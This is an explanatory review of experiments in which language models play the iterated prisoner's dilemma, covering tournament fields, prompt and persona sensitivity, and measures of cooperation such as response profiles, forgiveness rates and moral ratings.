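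Axelrod's field suited tit for tat because many entrants had designed their programs with its earlier win in mind. In reruns of the tournament, players cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. Adding 1 per cent noise reduced this to 65 per cent, and tit for tat lost first place. Some of the more elaborate original programs, which had gained little from their complexity before, did much better with noise. In the full library field, the best of them came fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent.

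In a blog post, *A new preprint*, Knight concludes that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." He is equally cautious about his own tournament, since even 272 strategies are a tiny sample of those possible. A larger field still reflects which strategies people chose to write or train. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the different kinds.

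A high rank in a mixed tournament shows only that the language model did well against those opponents, under those match settings. To claim that it is a good strategist in general, researchers need to test it against several quite different sets of opponents.

### Ten opponents or 240

Payne and Alloui-Cros chose ten scripted strategies, while *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used 240 from the library. A reader can learn ten rules and work out what a sensible player would have done in any match, but this is impractical with 240, and the code for some of them explains very little. A trained neural network in the library follows a fixed rule, but a reader can't tell from its weights whether it defected to punish or to test its opponent, which removes much of the benefit of using a scripted player.

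Large libraries also contain many near-duplicates. According to lecture slides from UMBC, an American university, Axelrod-Python has 24 variations on tit for tat, about 10% of its 240 strategies. A model that handles tit for tat well will probably do well against most of them, so its average score over the library will count that one ability many times. Small fields can be even more lopsided. Three of Payne and Alloui-Cros's ten strategies, or 30%, are versions of tit for tat. One remedy is to group similar strategies and weight each group equally.

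A small field can represent a larger one if researchers choose it by analysis. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the others predicted almost all the variation in overall scores in his second tournament. Knight and colleagues confirmed this in their reruns, where five opponents accounted for 96 per cent of the variance. The same five might predict much less in another field, and fame alone is no reason to expect ten well-known strategies to predict overall scores as well.

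A small field of opponents is less expensive to run because each model makes fewer decisions. Playing 240 opponents for 50 rounds with 20 repetitions takes 240,000 decisions from each model, compared with 10,000 for ten opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions across all seven of their tournaments. The budget for one run against a large library could instead pay for many repetitions against a few opponents, or for testing different instructions.

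Researchers can make the weighting of opponents less important by publishing the score for every pair of players. Matches in a round robin don't affect one another, so anyone can recalculate the totals with some opponents removed or counted twice. Knight and colleagues produced their millions of altered tournaments this way from one set of matches. The method also works for LLM agents if the model keeps no information from earlier matches and its instructions don't describe the field.

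## Prompting a language model to play

To get a move from an LLM agent, researchers write a prompt and convert the model's written answer into a move. Choices in either step can change how cooperative the model appears.

### One move, step by step

The program that runs the match sends the model a new request for every move. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the text has to include everything it needs. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models the rules and payoffs, the goal of maximising total score, the termination probability and the moves so far, and asked for reasons followed by a single letter. Paraphrased, a request of this kind for the third round might look like this:

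> You are playing a repeated game with one opponent. In each round you both choose C or D at the same time. If you both choose C, you get 3 points each. If you both choose D, you get 1 point each. If only one of you chooses D, that player gets 5 points and the other gets 0. After each round there is a 10 per cent chance that the match ends. Try to score as many points in total as you can. In round 1, you both chose C. In round 2, you chose C and your opponent chose D. Explain your thinking, then finish with one letter, C or D.

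The program waits for both moves before it reveals either. It then awards the points, adds the round to the history and, if the match continues, sends the next request.

The program has to find the move in the model's answer before it can award points. This step, parsing, can fail if the model mentions both letters or declines to choose. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, asked for answers in JSON, a standard data format, with one field for the move and one for a short reason. If their program still couldn't find a valid move after one retry, it recorded a defection.

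Treating an unreadable answer as a defection keeps the match going, but it biases the cooperation rate downwards. If 5 per cent of the answers from a model that always cooperates are unreadable, the model will appear to defect 5 per cent of the time. The effect is like noise that only turns cooperation into defection. Opponents also respond to the false defections, and a single one makes grim trigger defect for the rest of the match. Ye and colleagues mark unreadable answers in their logs so that other researchers can leave them out of the count, but leaving them out doesn't undo the retaliation.

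### What the instructions can change

The goal stated in the prompt determines which moves count as mistakes. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, constant defection wins by 14 points to 9, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting wins by 32 to 27. A model told to maximise its total should prefer the second strategy, but one told to beat its opponent has no reason to, because both strategies win by 5 points.

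Some researchers also give the model a persona, a description of the character it should play. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 personas for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, including a woman who still trusts people after clients cheated her and a man who retaliates if anyone betrays him. Four small open-weights models played these characters in 15-round matches with the usual payoffs against GPT-4.1 mini, which had a fixed prompt. The two players exchanged a few sentences in Portuguese before each choice.

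Both players cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds. Phi4 and Ministral 3 3B cooperated consistently, while two Gemma models varied more in their play. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most reliably. The two personas that Leon and colleagues classed as analytical were more likely to exploit the opponent, but this is weak evidence because each persona played only eight matches. The opponent was also a language model, which makes it harder to tell whether a persona caused a defection or the opponent provoked it.

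The language of the instructions can also matter. Leon and colleagues describe an experiment by Proverbio and colleagues (2025) in which four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperated more when instructed in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. The story around the game can matter too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to context, such as whether the other player was a diplomatic partner or a casual friend. GPT-4 and Llama 2 reasoned better about the structure of the game.

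The instructions can also be vague about how likely a match is to end after each round. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), matches last 30 rounds, but the model is told only that there is a good chance of another round, so it can't determine whether that chance is above two thirds, the threshold at which cooperating becomes the best reply to tit for tat.

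Without a history, a model can't play tit for tat or any other responsive strategy. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) compared a player without a history with one that kept a cumulative record. The form of the record varies too. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* supplied earlier rounds as previous messages in a chat. A model's past moves then look like its own earlier replies, which might encourage it to repeat them.

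It also matters whether the model gives its reasons before or after its move, because each word it writes depends on the words before it. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the reasons come first, so they can influence the move, though they don't necessarily do so. In the format that Ye and colleagues used, the move comes first, so the written reason can only justify a choice the model has already made.

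Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. A model that answers with one letter and has a 60 per cent chance of choosing C at temperature 1 has a 64 per cent chance at 0.7, 79 per cent at 0.3 and 100 per cent at 0. A low temperature can therefore make a slight preference look like a fixed rule. Payne and Alloui-Cros set the temperature to 0.7 for Claude and the newer GPT model but left Gemini at its default, so some of the difference between these models could come from the settings.

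Researchers also have to decide what to tell the model about its opponent. The sample prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) states that all players want to maximise their points and may adapt their strategies. This would be misleading if the opponent were tit for tat, which has no aim and never changes its rule.

Researchers can choose among prompts by testing several first. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* did this in a pilot study and used the prompt that gave the most consistent results. This reduces random variation, but the other prompts might have led to different conclusions, and using only the most consistent one would hide that.

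### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. Their main model was gpt-5.2, and they repeated the experiment with claude-haiku-4-5, gemini-2.5-flash and deepseek-v3.2, with the temperature set to 0.3. Each match lasted ten rounds and used the usual payoffs. A model played either a copy of itself with the same prompt or one of four scripted strategies: tit for tat, random, always cooperate and always defect. They ran each condition 30 times.

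Ye and colleagues wrote the same persona as a prose paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table. It described a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour, and tries to gain an advantage while staying competitive. When copies of gpt-5.2 played each other, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2.

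The same researchers published a fuller analysis in October. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that cooperation between copies of gpt-5.2 was 98.2 per cent with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. The table below shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when each of the other formats replaced the paragraph. Between copies, every change was a decrease. For scripted opponents, the figure is the average size of the change across all four, whether up or down.

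| Model | List, scripted opponents | List, copies | Table, scripted opponents | Table, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Even deepseek-v3.2 is less stable than the 1-point gap suggests, since its cooperation changed by about 10 points on average against scripted opponents.

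Layout alone makes a large difference for two of the models. Copies of gpt-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the list, and copies of claude-haiku-4-5 cooperated 63 points more. The list and the table contain the same four phrases, word for word, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style". The paragraph and the list are harder to compare because they arguably differ slightly in meaning. The list turns "staying competitive" from a passing remark into a separate instruction.

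Against always cooperate, however, gpt-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph in the May study. This is the largest difference possible against this opponent, so the model must have cooperated in every round with the paragraph and defected in every round with the table. Yet in the October results, copies of gpt-5.2 with the table persona cooperated with each other about 97 per cent of the time. The table persona would therefore seem to make the model ruthless if tested only against scripted opponents, but to have almost no effect if tested only between copies.

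Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to interaction, which can amplify or weaken the effect of a prompt. To illustrate amplification, suppose a player follows grim trigger, except that a new prompt makes it defect in the first round half the time. Over ten rounds against always cooperate, its cooperation rate falls only from 100 to 95 per cent. Against a copy of itself, the rate falls from 100 to 30 per cent, because a first-round defection by either copy ends cooperation.

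But interaction can't be the whole explanation for gpt-5.2. With the table persona, it defected against always cooperate from the first round, before it had seen any of the opponent's moves, whereas against a copy of itself it must usually have opened by cooperating. The instructions describe a scripted opponent as following a fixed policy and a copy as another model with the same kind of prompt, and a model might well play differently against each. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would need to use the same description of the opponent in both settings.

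### Framing and history

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona the same but changed how they described the game. One version described the moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. Another described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. This description doesn't fit the payoffs, because defecting always earns at least 1 point and cooperating may earn nothing.

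In the May study, moral wording raised gpt-5.2's cooperation. The October results suggest that this large effect is specific to that model. When copies of the same model played each other, moral wording raised cooperation by 19 points in gpt-5.2 and 2 points in deepseek-v3.2. Cooperation fell by 9 points in gemini-2.5-flash, but neither that change nor the one in claude-haiku-4-5 was statistically significant.

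The format of the history mattered less. Ye and colleagues presented it as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. When copies of the same model played each other, the format made a significant difference only for gpt-5.2, by at most 6 points. The largest gap for gemini-2.5-flash was 14 points, but its results varied too much between runs for the gap to be significant.

The figures for gpt-5.2 are hard to reconcile. If moral wording raised cooperation by 19 percentage points, the rate with the standard wording was at most 81 per cent. But the model cooperated 98 per cent of the time in the persona test, with the same prose persona. The printed instructions for the framing test include the goal of maximising total points, whereas the basic template asks for a "reasonable action". The stated goal may explain the gap, but Ye and colleagues did not test it separately.

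They also changed one feature at a time, so their experiment can't show whether the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the history format might matter more with the list persona than with the paragraph persona. Testing every combination of three personas, three descriptions and four histories would take 36 prompts and 64,800 decisions per model, compared with at most 18,000 decisions for testing the features separately.

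### Auditing a claim

Ye and colleagues argue from these results that the more researchers want to conclude from a claim, the more thoroughly they should test it. They propose an audit called TRAILS, which lists the features of a simulation that researchers could vary. Varying some features, such as the model or how much of the history it is shown, changes the simulation itself, while varying others, such as a persona's layout, changes only how the same simulation appears in the text.

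Under an accompanying checklist, researchers state their claim, choose which features to vary, and decide which of them should affect the result. Before looking at the data, they also set a criterion for whether the claim has survived. They report how much the results changed and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. By this standard, the claim that gpt-5.2 cooperates stably with its copies is sensitive to implementation, because a persona's layout should not affect cooperation. Moral wording could reasonably affect it, so a claim about cooperation should specify the wording.

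Ye and colleagues consider three objections. One is that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices. They agree, but say that other fields have established ways to check for this and that simulations with language models need their own. Another is that language models aren't people, so their behaviour can't be evidence about human society, however much it is tested. They answer that researchers already use such simulations to assess policies, and that claims which survive an audit deserve more weight, even if human evidence remains stronger. This objection has little force against mixed tournaments when the aim is to learn about the models themselves.

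The last objection is that testing prompts takes too many resources. Ye and colleagues reply that exploratory work needs only a light audit, and that researchers can focus on the features most likely to affect their claim if they report what they left untested. For a tournament, even two or three layouts of the same prompt would be a useful start. But if Ye and colleagues had compared only the paragraph and table layouts in games between copies of gpt-5.2, they would have found a difference of about 1 point and missed the 75-point fall.

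### Recall or reasoning

A model that plays well may be working out a good move or drawing on what it has learned about a famous game. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75 per cent termination probability, Gemini once justified cooperating by naming tit for tat and describing it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving. It also gave the expected match length as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, apparently because it divided 1 by the chance of continuing rather than the chance of ending. Cooperating with tit for tat would have been sensible in a four-round match, but not in one expected to be this short.

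Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall was of limited use in their tournaments because matches ended at random, some opponents were unpredictable, and no literature existed on matches between language models. A model couldn't simply remember the winning strategy, so it had to reason about the opponent and the likely length of the match.

A model can play well without remembering who won a particular tournament. Tit for tat works without any information about the match length or the opponent's identity, so a model that knows the rule can apply it to an opponent nobody has described before. Axelrod had already announced random endings for his second tournament, so those are not new either. Even a model that cooperates less in shorter matches may be applying a textbook result. The tournaments show that the models could use what they knew under new conditions, but not that they could have played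 well without knowing the literature.

Some recent experiments disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never mentions the prisoner's dilemma in its instructions and calls the moves blue and yellow. The temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, to match an earlier experiment with people. The models play 100 rounds and answer with a single letter, which leaves no room for written reasoning. The disguise makes recognition less likely, but a model could still identify the game from the order of the payoffs, which is unchanged. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers would need to have the same models also play an undisguised version with the same payoffs.

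*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* calls the moves A and B and uses payoffs such as 4.2 and 8.9. In its sample game, B earns each player more whatever the other does, as defection does in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But the model earns 7.9 points when both choose B and only 4.2 when both choose A, so mutual B doesn't leave both players worse off, as mutual defection would. The game is therefore a good test of whether a model responds to the payoffs instead of treating the game as a prisoner's dilemma, but not of whether it can sustain cooperation.

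*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* hides the task description, so the model has to work out much of the game by trial and error. Recall helps less because the model has little to recognise, but a poor result could mean that it failed to learn the rules and not that it reasoned badly about them.

Cooperation between copies of gpt-5.2 fell from 98 to 23 per cent when researchers changed the layout of its persona. Neither explanation fits this result neatly, because a player that always recalled tit for tat, or one that worked out a fixed best strategy from the payoffs, would cooperate with its copy whatever the layout. The model's play must also have depended on something else in the prompt.

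A more direct test would change the payoffs so that tit for tat is no longer the best strategy. Suppose a match has a 50 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and the model knows that its opponent copies its previous move. If the temptation payoff is 4, cooperating throughout earns an expected 6 points, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5.33. If the temptation payoff is 5, cooperating still earns 6, but alternating earns 6.67. A model that calculates from the payoffs should cooperate in the first version and alternate in the second, while a model that only recalls that tit for tat does well would cooperate in both.

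## Measuring behaviour as well as score

Two models can finish a match with the same score after playing very differently, so researchers also measure how each one played. A player's total score reflects how well its moves worked against a particular set of opponents. Its win count is the number of matches in which it outscored its opponent, and its cooperation rate is the share of moves on which it cooperated, regardless of score.

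### Score, wins and cooperation rate

With the usual payoffs, the winner of a match is simply the player who defected more often. Both players earn the same when they make the same move, and a player who defects alone gains 5 points on the other. The final margin is therefore

player's score − opponent's score = 5 × (player's defections − opponent's defections).

Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match because it defects only after its opponent does, but it can still win a tournament if both players score highly in enough of its matches.

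Axelrod-Python's *Calculate Morality Metrics* uses four strategies and 200-round matches as its example. The table shows how they compare, leaving out matches between copies.

| Strategy | Total score | Matches won | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1,200 | 0 | 100% |
| Always defect | 1,408 | 3 | 0% |
| Tit for tat | 1,399 | 0 | 67% |
| Grim trigger | 1,399 | 0 | 67% |

The always-defect strategy finishes first by 9 points. If a second tit-for-tat player joins, both tit-for-tat players and grim trigger tie for first with 1,999 points each, and always-defect drops to last with 1,612. It is still the only player to win any matches, and it wins every match it plays.

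The cooperation rate also does not show how a player's behaviour varies between opponents. Tit for tat's 67 per cent is an average of full cooperation with two opponents and almost none with the third. A player that cooperated at random two thirds of the time would have the same rate. Axelrod-Python's *Further capabilities in the library* lists wins, scores, cooperation and the moves that follow each outcome as separate results.

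An average over a whole match also hides when a player defects. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, against one another and against scripted strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time overall, but in ten-round matches with a known end, it cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round.

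Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as an end in itself, or that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. But Claude did cooperate less as the match went on, after starting at nearly 100 per cent in round one. Some of that fall could be retaliation, since some of its opponents always defected. Comparing its cooperation rates in rounds nine and ten, separately for opponents that had cooperated until then, would isolate the effect of knowing when the match ends.

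### The response profile

Researchers write the four probabilities in a response profile as P(C|CC), P(C|CD), P(C|DC) and P(C|DD). The player's own move comes first in each pair, so P(C|CD) is the chance that it cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected. Tit for tat's profile is (1, 0, 1, 0) and grim trigger's is (1, 0, 0, 0).

Here is an invented match of ten rounds:

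| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |

We work out the profile by counting, for each outcome, how often the player cooperated in the next round. Round ten has no next round, which leaves nine observations.

| Previous outcome | Rounds | Cooperated next | Estimate |
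|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1, 2, 5 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| CD | 3, 6, 7 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| DC | 4, 9 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| DD | 8 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The player lost 23 points to 28 and cooperated 70 per cent of the time. According to its profile, it never defected right after its opponent had cooperated, and it left one of four defections unpunished, which looks like generous tit for tat.

But these estimates use very few observations. One case out of three is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The single observation after mutual defection is almost useless for estimating a probability. Cooperative players make this problem worse, because they rarely reach any outcome other than mutual cooperation. A ten-round match of unbroken cooperation gives nine observations for estimating P(C|CC) and none for the other probabilities. Estimating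 a probability near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 observations of the relevant outcome.

Pooling many matches enlarges the sample, but it can mix different behaviours. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, so its reply to a defection depends on whether the opponent also defected in the round before. Its P(C|CD) is 1 against alternator, averages 2/3 against random, and is 1/2 against always defect. The measured profile varies even though the rule is fixed, because the profile ignores everything before the previous round. Payne and Alloui-Cros estimated such profiles for models that could see up to 20 earlier moves. As Pal and colleagues point out, those figures summarise how the models behaved in particular matches and aren't necessarily the strategies they followed.

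### Asking for the profile directly

Because some outcomes are rare in play, Pal and colleagues asked each model directly for its next move after each outcome. They described the game in neutral terms, called the moves L and R, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. Each model answered 50 times for the first round and 50 times for each of the four outcomes. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers.

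| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | about 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

Any two of these models would only cooperate in a noiseless match, apart from Gemini's occasional opening defection. Their profiles show differences in strategy that such a match would hide. GPT-4o plays grim trigger, while Claude plays Forgiver, which defects only after its opponent has exploited it.

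A full profile also predicts play under untested conditions, such as when each model plays a copy of itself and errors are very rare. Two players with GPT-4o's profile would stop cooperating after the first error and average about 1 point a round in the long run. Two with Claude's profile would take turns defecting until a second error restored cooperation, and would average about 2.75. Two with GPT-5's profile would usually return to cooperation within a few rounds, so their average would stay close to 3.

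Pal and colleagues also checked whether each strategy was an equilibrium. They call a strategy a partner if it is an equilibrium and cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and a rival if it never scores less than its opponent. All five models' strategies were partners in an endless match, but when the match had a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's were still equilibria.

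Claude's strategy fails the test because an opponent could gain by exploiting it, but the gain is only about 1 point in 300. Against Forgiver, a constant defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for an expected 301 points at that setting, while a cooperator earns 300.

Small changes to the instructions produced different strategies. Llama switched to grim trigger once the prompt stated any chance of the game ending. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. Many tournament prompts set a similar goal, so profiles measured under the neutral prompt may be a poor guide to how models play in tournaments. Tournament prompts also often ask for written reasons before the move, which this study's prompt did not. GPT-5 could still reason before answering because the researchers ran it at high reasoning effort.

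When the researchers described two previous rounds instead of one, Claude defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if its opponent had exploited it in the round before. Its one-round profile doesn't show this. Repeating a prompt 50 times measures how consistently a model answers that prompt, so even 50 identical answers don't mean it would respond the same way after a different history.

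The researchers also calculated the scores these strategies would earn against one another in 15 versions of the game. Claude's strategy came first in 12 of them when each strategy also played against a copy of itself. This result applies to a field of five mostly cooperative strategies, which did not include always defect or an extortioner.

### Niceness, forgiveness and moral ratings

Researchers also quantify Axelrod's traits, but don't always define them the same way. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Nicoló Fontana and colleagues count a player as nice in a match if it isn't the first to defect. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, by Mukul Singh and two colleagues at Microsoft, bases niceness on cooperating in the first round. A player that cooperates once and then defects forever could be nice under the Microsoft definition but not under Fontana's.

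The invented match shows how the other measures work:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Unprovoked defections that the player answers at once with a defection | 3 of 4 |
| Forgiveness, immediate | Opponent's defections after which the player cooperates in the next round | 1 of 4 |
| Forgiveness, Axelrod's sense | Times the player stops defecting once the opponent cooperates | 2 of 2 |
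| Troublemaking | Opponent's cooperative moves that the player answers with a defection | 0 of 5 |
| Emulation | Moves that copy the opponent's previous move | 8 of 9 |

The same player can have a forgiveness rate of 25 per cent or 100 per cent, depending on how forgiveness is defined. Singh and colleagues count a player as forgiving only if it cooperates on the move immediately after its opponent defects. By this measure tit for tat never forgives, although Axelrod praised it as forgiving. The measure also adds no information to a retaliation rate that counts every defection by the opponent, because the two rates must add up to 100 per cent. Fontana and colleagues instead lower a player's forgiveness score each time the player keeps defecting after its opponent has tried to make peace.

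In 2014, Tyler Singer-Clark proposed several moral ratings for whole tournaments. The good-partner rating is the share of matches in which a player cooperated at least as often as its opponent. With the usual payoffs, this equals the share of matches the player didn't win. In the four-strategy example, always defect has a rating of 0 and the other three have a rating of 1.

Eigenjesus gives more credit for cooperating with cooperative players. To rate a player, it takes the player's cooperation rate with each player, including itself, multiplies it by that player's rating, and adds up the results. The player's rating is proportional to this sum. Because the ratings depend on one another, they are solved together, like simultaneous equations. Suppose always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger all have rating x, and always defect has 0. Each of the first three cooperates fully with itself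 and the other two, so its sum is x + x + x = 3x, and their ratings remain equal. Scaling the ratings so that their squares add up to 1 gives these three 0.58 each, as Axelrod-Python's page reports.

The always-cooperate strategy loses nothing under Eigenjesus when it cooperates with a defector. Eigenmoses changes this by rescaling cooperation rates to run from −1, for constant defection, to 1, for constant cooperation. Ratings can then be negative, and cooperating with a negatively rated player lowers a player's own rating. Under Eigenmoses, tit for tat and grim trigger both get 0.60, always cooperate gets 0.37 and always defect gets −0.37. The two ratings express different moral views, and we can't tell from either rating which view is right. Both also depend on which players are in the tournament, so a model's Eigenmoses rating in one tournament isn't comparable with its rating in another.

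### Matching play to known strategies

Another approach asks which known strategy best explains a player's moves. Economists developed strategy frequency estimation for experiments with people. For each candidate strategy, the method counts how many of the player's moves match what that strategy would have done. If the player makes errors with probability e, and m of its n moves match, the likelihood of the sequence is

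(1 − e)^m × e^(n − m).

The method then finds the mix of strategies and the error rate that best explain all the sequences together.

In the invented match, tit for tat agrees with nine of the player's ten moves, compared with seven for always cooperate, six for both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, and three for always defect. Assuming a 10 per cent error rate, the player's moves are 81 times as likely under tit for tat as under always cooperate. But tit for two tats also agrees with nine moves, so tit for tat looks like a clear winner only if tit for two tats is left off the list of candidates.

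Fitting a long list of strategies to short histories risks overfitting, which means mistaking chance for a pattern. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) therefore used only the most common strategies when it applied the method to people playing an AI opponent. It attributed grim trigger to 55.6 per cent of them when the players could communicate only before the match. Communication throughout the match cut that share by 43.2 percentage points, and the share for always cooperate rose to 40.1 per cent.

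*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) replaced the likelihood calculation with machine-learning classifiers. According to Pal and colleagues, the researchers trained the classifiers on games played by always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift, with a few random errors. They then applied them to ten-round matches between models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strategies the classifiers identified depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese. Such a classifier must divide its probability among the four strategies it was trained on, so it labels even a player using none of them.

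A model's moves alone can't show what it believes about its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* studies a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by estimating, after each sentence of its reasoning, the probability that the opponent always cooperates and the probability that the model will defect. If these estimates accurately reflect what drives the model's choice, they could help distinguish a model that defects because it has recognised an easy target from one that defects out of caution.

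### Early results against random opponents

In 2024, Fontana and colleagues applied several of these measures to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced. Each opponent cooperated with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 matches of 100 rounds at each setting.

Before the main experiment, the researchers tested whether the models understood the prompt by asking about the rules, past moves and current totals. The models answered most questions with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy, though Llama 2 had trouble adding up its points until the researchers put the totals in the prompt. They also limited the record to the last ten rounds, because with the full history Llama 2 gradually went back to cooperating with an opponent that always defected. The shorter record made Llama 2 play more sensibly, but it also means the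 researchers adjusted its behaviour before measuring it.

Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with every opponent that ever defected, but almost always with opponents that never did. Llama 2 hardly cooperated until its opponent's cooperation rate passed 40 per cent, and cooperated much more as the rate rose above 60 per cent. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20 to 40 per cent of the time with hostile opponents and never cooperated fully with friendly ones.

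Strategy frequency estimation matched Llama 3 to grim trigger throughout. It matched Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to grim trigger against hostile opponents, and to the always-cooperate strategy once the opponent's cooperation rate passed 60 per cent. A player can't be following both rules. A simpler explanation for Llama 2 is that it cooperated when defections were rare in the last ten rounds, and none of the candidate strategies worked that way.

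The researchers describe Llama 3 as exploitative, but its defections were correct play. Against the study's opponents, which cooperate with probability α, defection is the best reply and earns 1 + α more points a round than cooperation. Llama 3 also did not exploit the opponent from which it had the most to gain. They describe the other two models as more cooperative than people, but the figures for people come from earlier experiments in which participants played one another and cooperation could bring cooperation in return.

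The trait scores have a similar weakness. All three models were usually nice, but that is easy against a random opponent, which often defects first. A random player would be nice in two thirds of its matches against another random player, if neither counts as defecting first when both defect in the same round. Fontana and colleagues plotted a random player's scores alongside the models', which makes the models' scores easier to judge. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory in the same setting, as tit for tat is.

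### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* measures whether a model treats fair and unfair partners differently. Jung and colleagues take the model's cooperation rate with generous opponents and subtract its rate with extortionate ones, which take more than their share. They also calculate how much less often the model cooperates after being betrayed than after mutual cooperation, P(C|CC) − P(C|CD). Each model played every opponent 50 times.

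| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (7B) | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Instruction-following | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | Instruction-following | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Tit for tat would score about 0.89 and 1 against the same opponents. Always cooperate would score 0 on both, but it would earn more points than tit for tat against the extortioners.

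The three reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt more to their partners, but Olmo adapted less than Gemma, so the group's average depends heavily on Qwen. The output formats also differed, since the reasoning models could use up to 60 lines of thinking while the others had to explain themselves in under 100 words.

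The researchers then reminded Qwen and Llama that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen's difference between partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80 because it now kept cooperating with generous opponents. The summary table overstates this increase by comparing 0.80 with 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models. Llama's drop after betrayal improved slightly, from −0.28 to −0.18, but the table makes it look worse by comparing −0.18 with the group average of −0.07.

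*SODE* also includes single rounds against strangers with a reputation score. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more. Without a score, reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the other models 20 per cent, but the trial set contained only ten such rounds.

### 240 strategies and ten people

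Singh and colleagues tried to measure how quickly models adapt as well as how they score. They ran a tournament against 240 scripted strategies and also replaced one strategy with another in the middle of a match. Ten people also played against a fixed strategy, a strategy that switched, and the best-performing model. The text doesn't name any of the models.

The paper contradicts itself on its main comparison, whether models or people adapt faster. The abstract says that models rival or surpass people, and the results section says that people adapted more slowly, but the introduction lists models' slower adaptation among the paper's contributions. In the paper's table, models took 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch and people took 5.4, which supports the abstract. The text also says that people cooperated more in the long run after the switch, but the table gives 62.3 per cent for people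 and 66.8 per cent for models.

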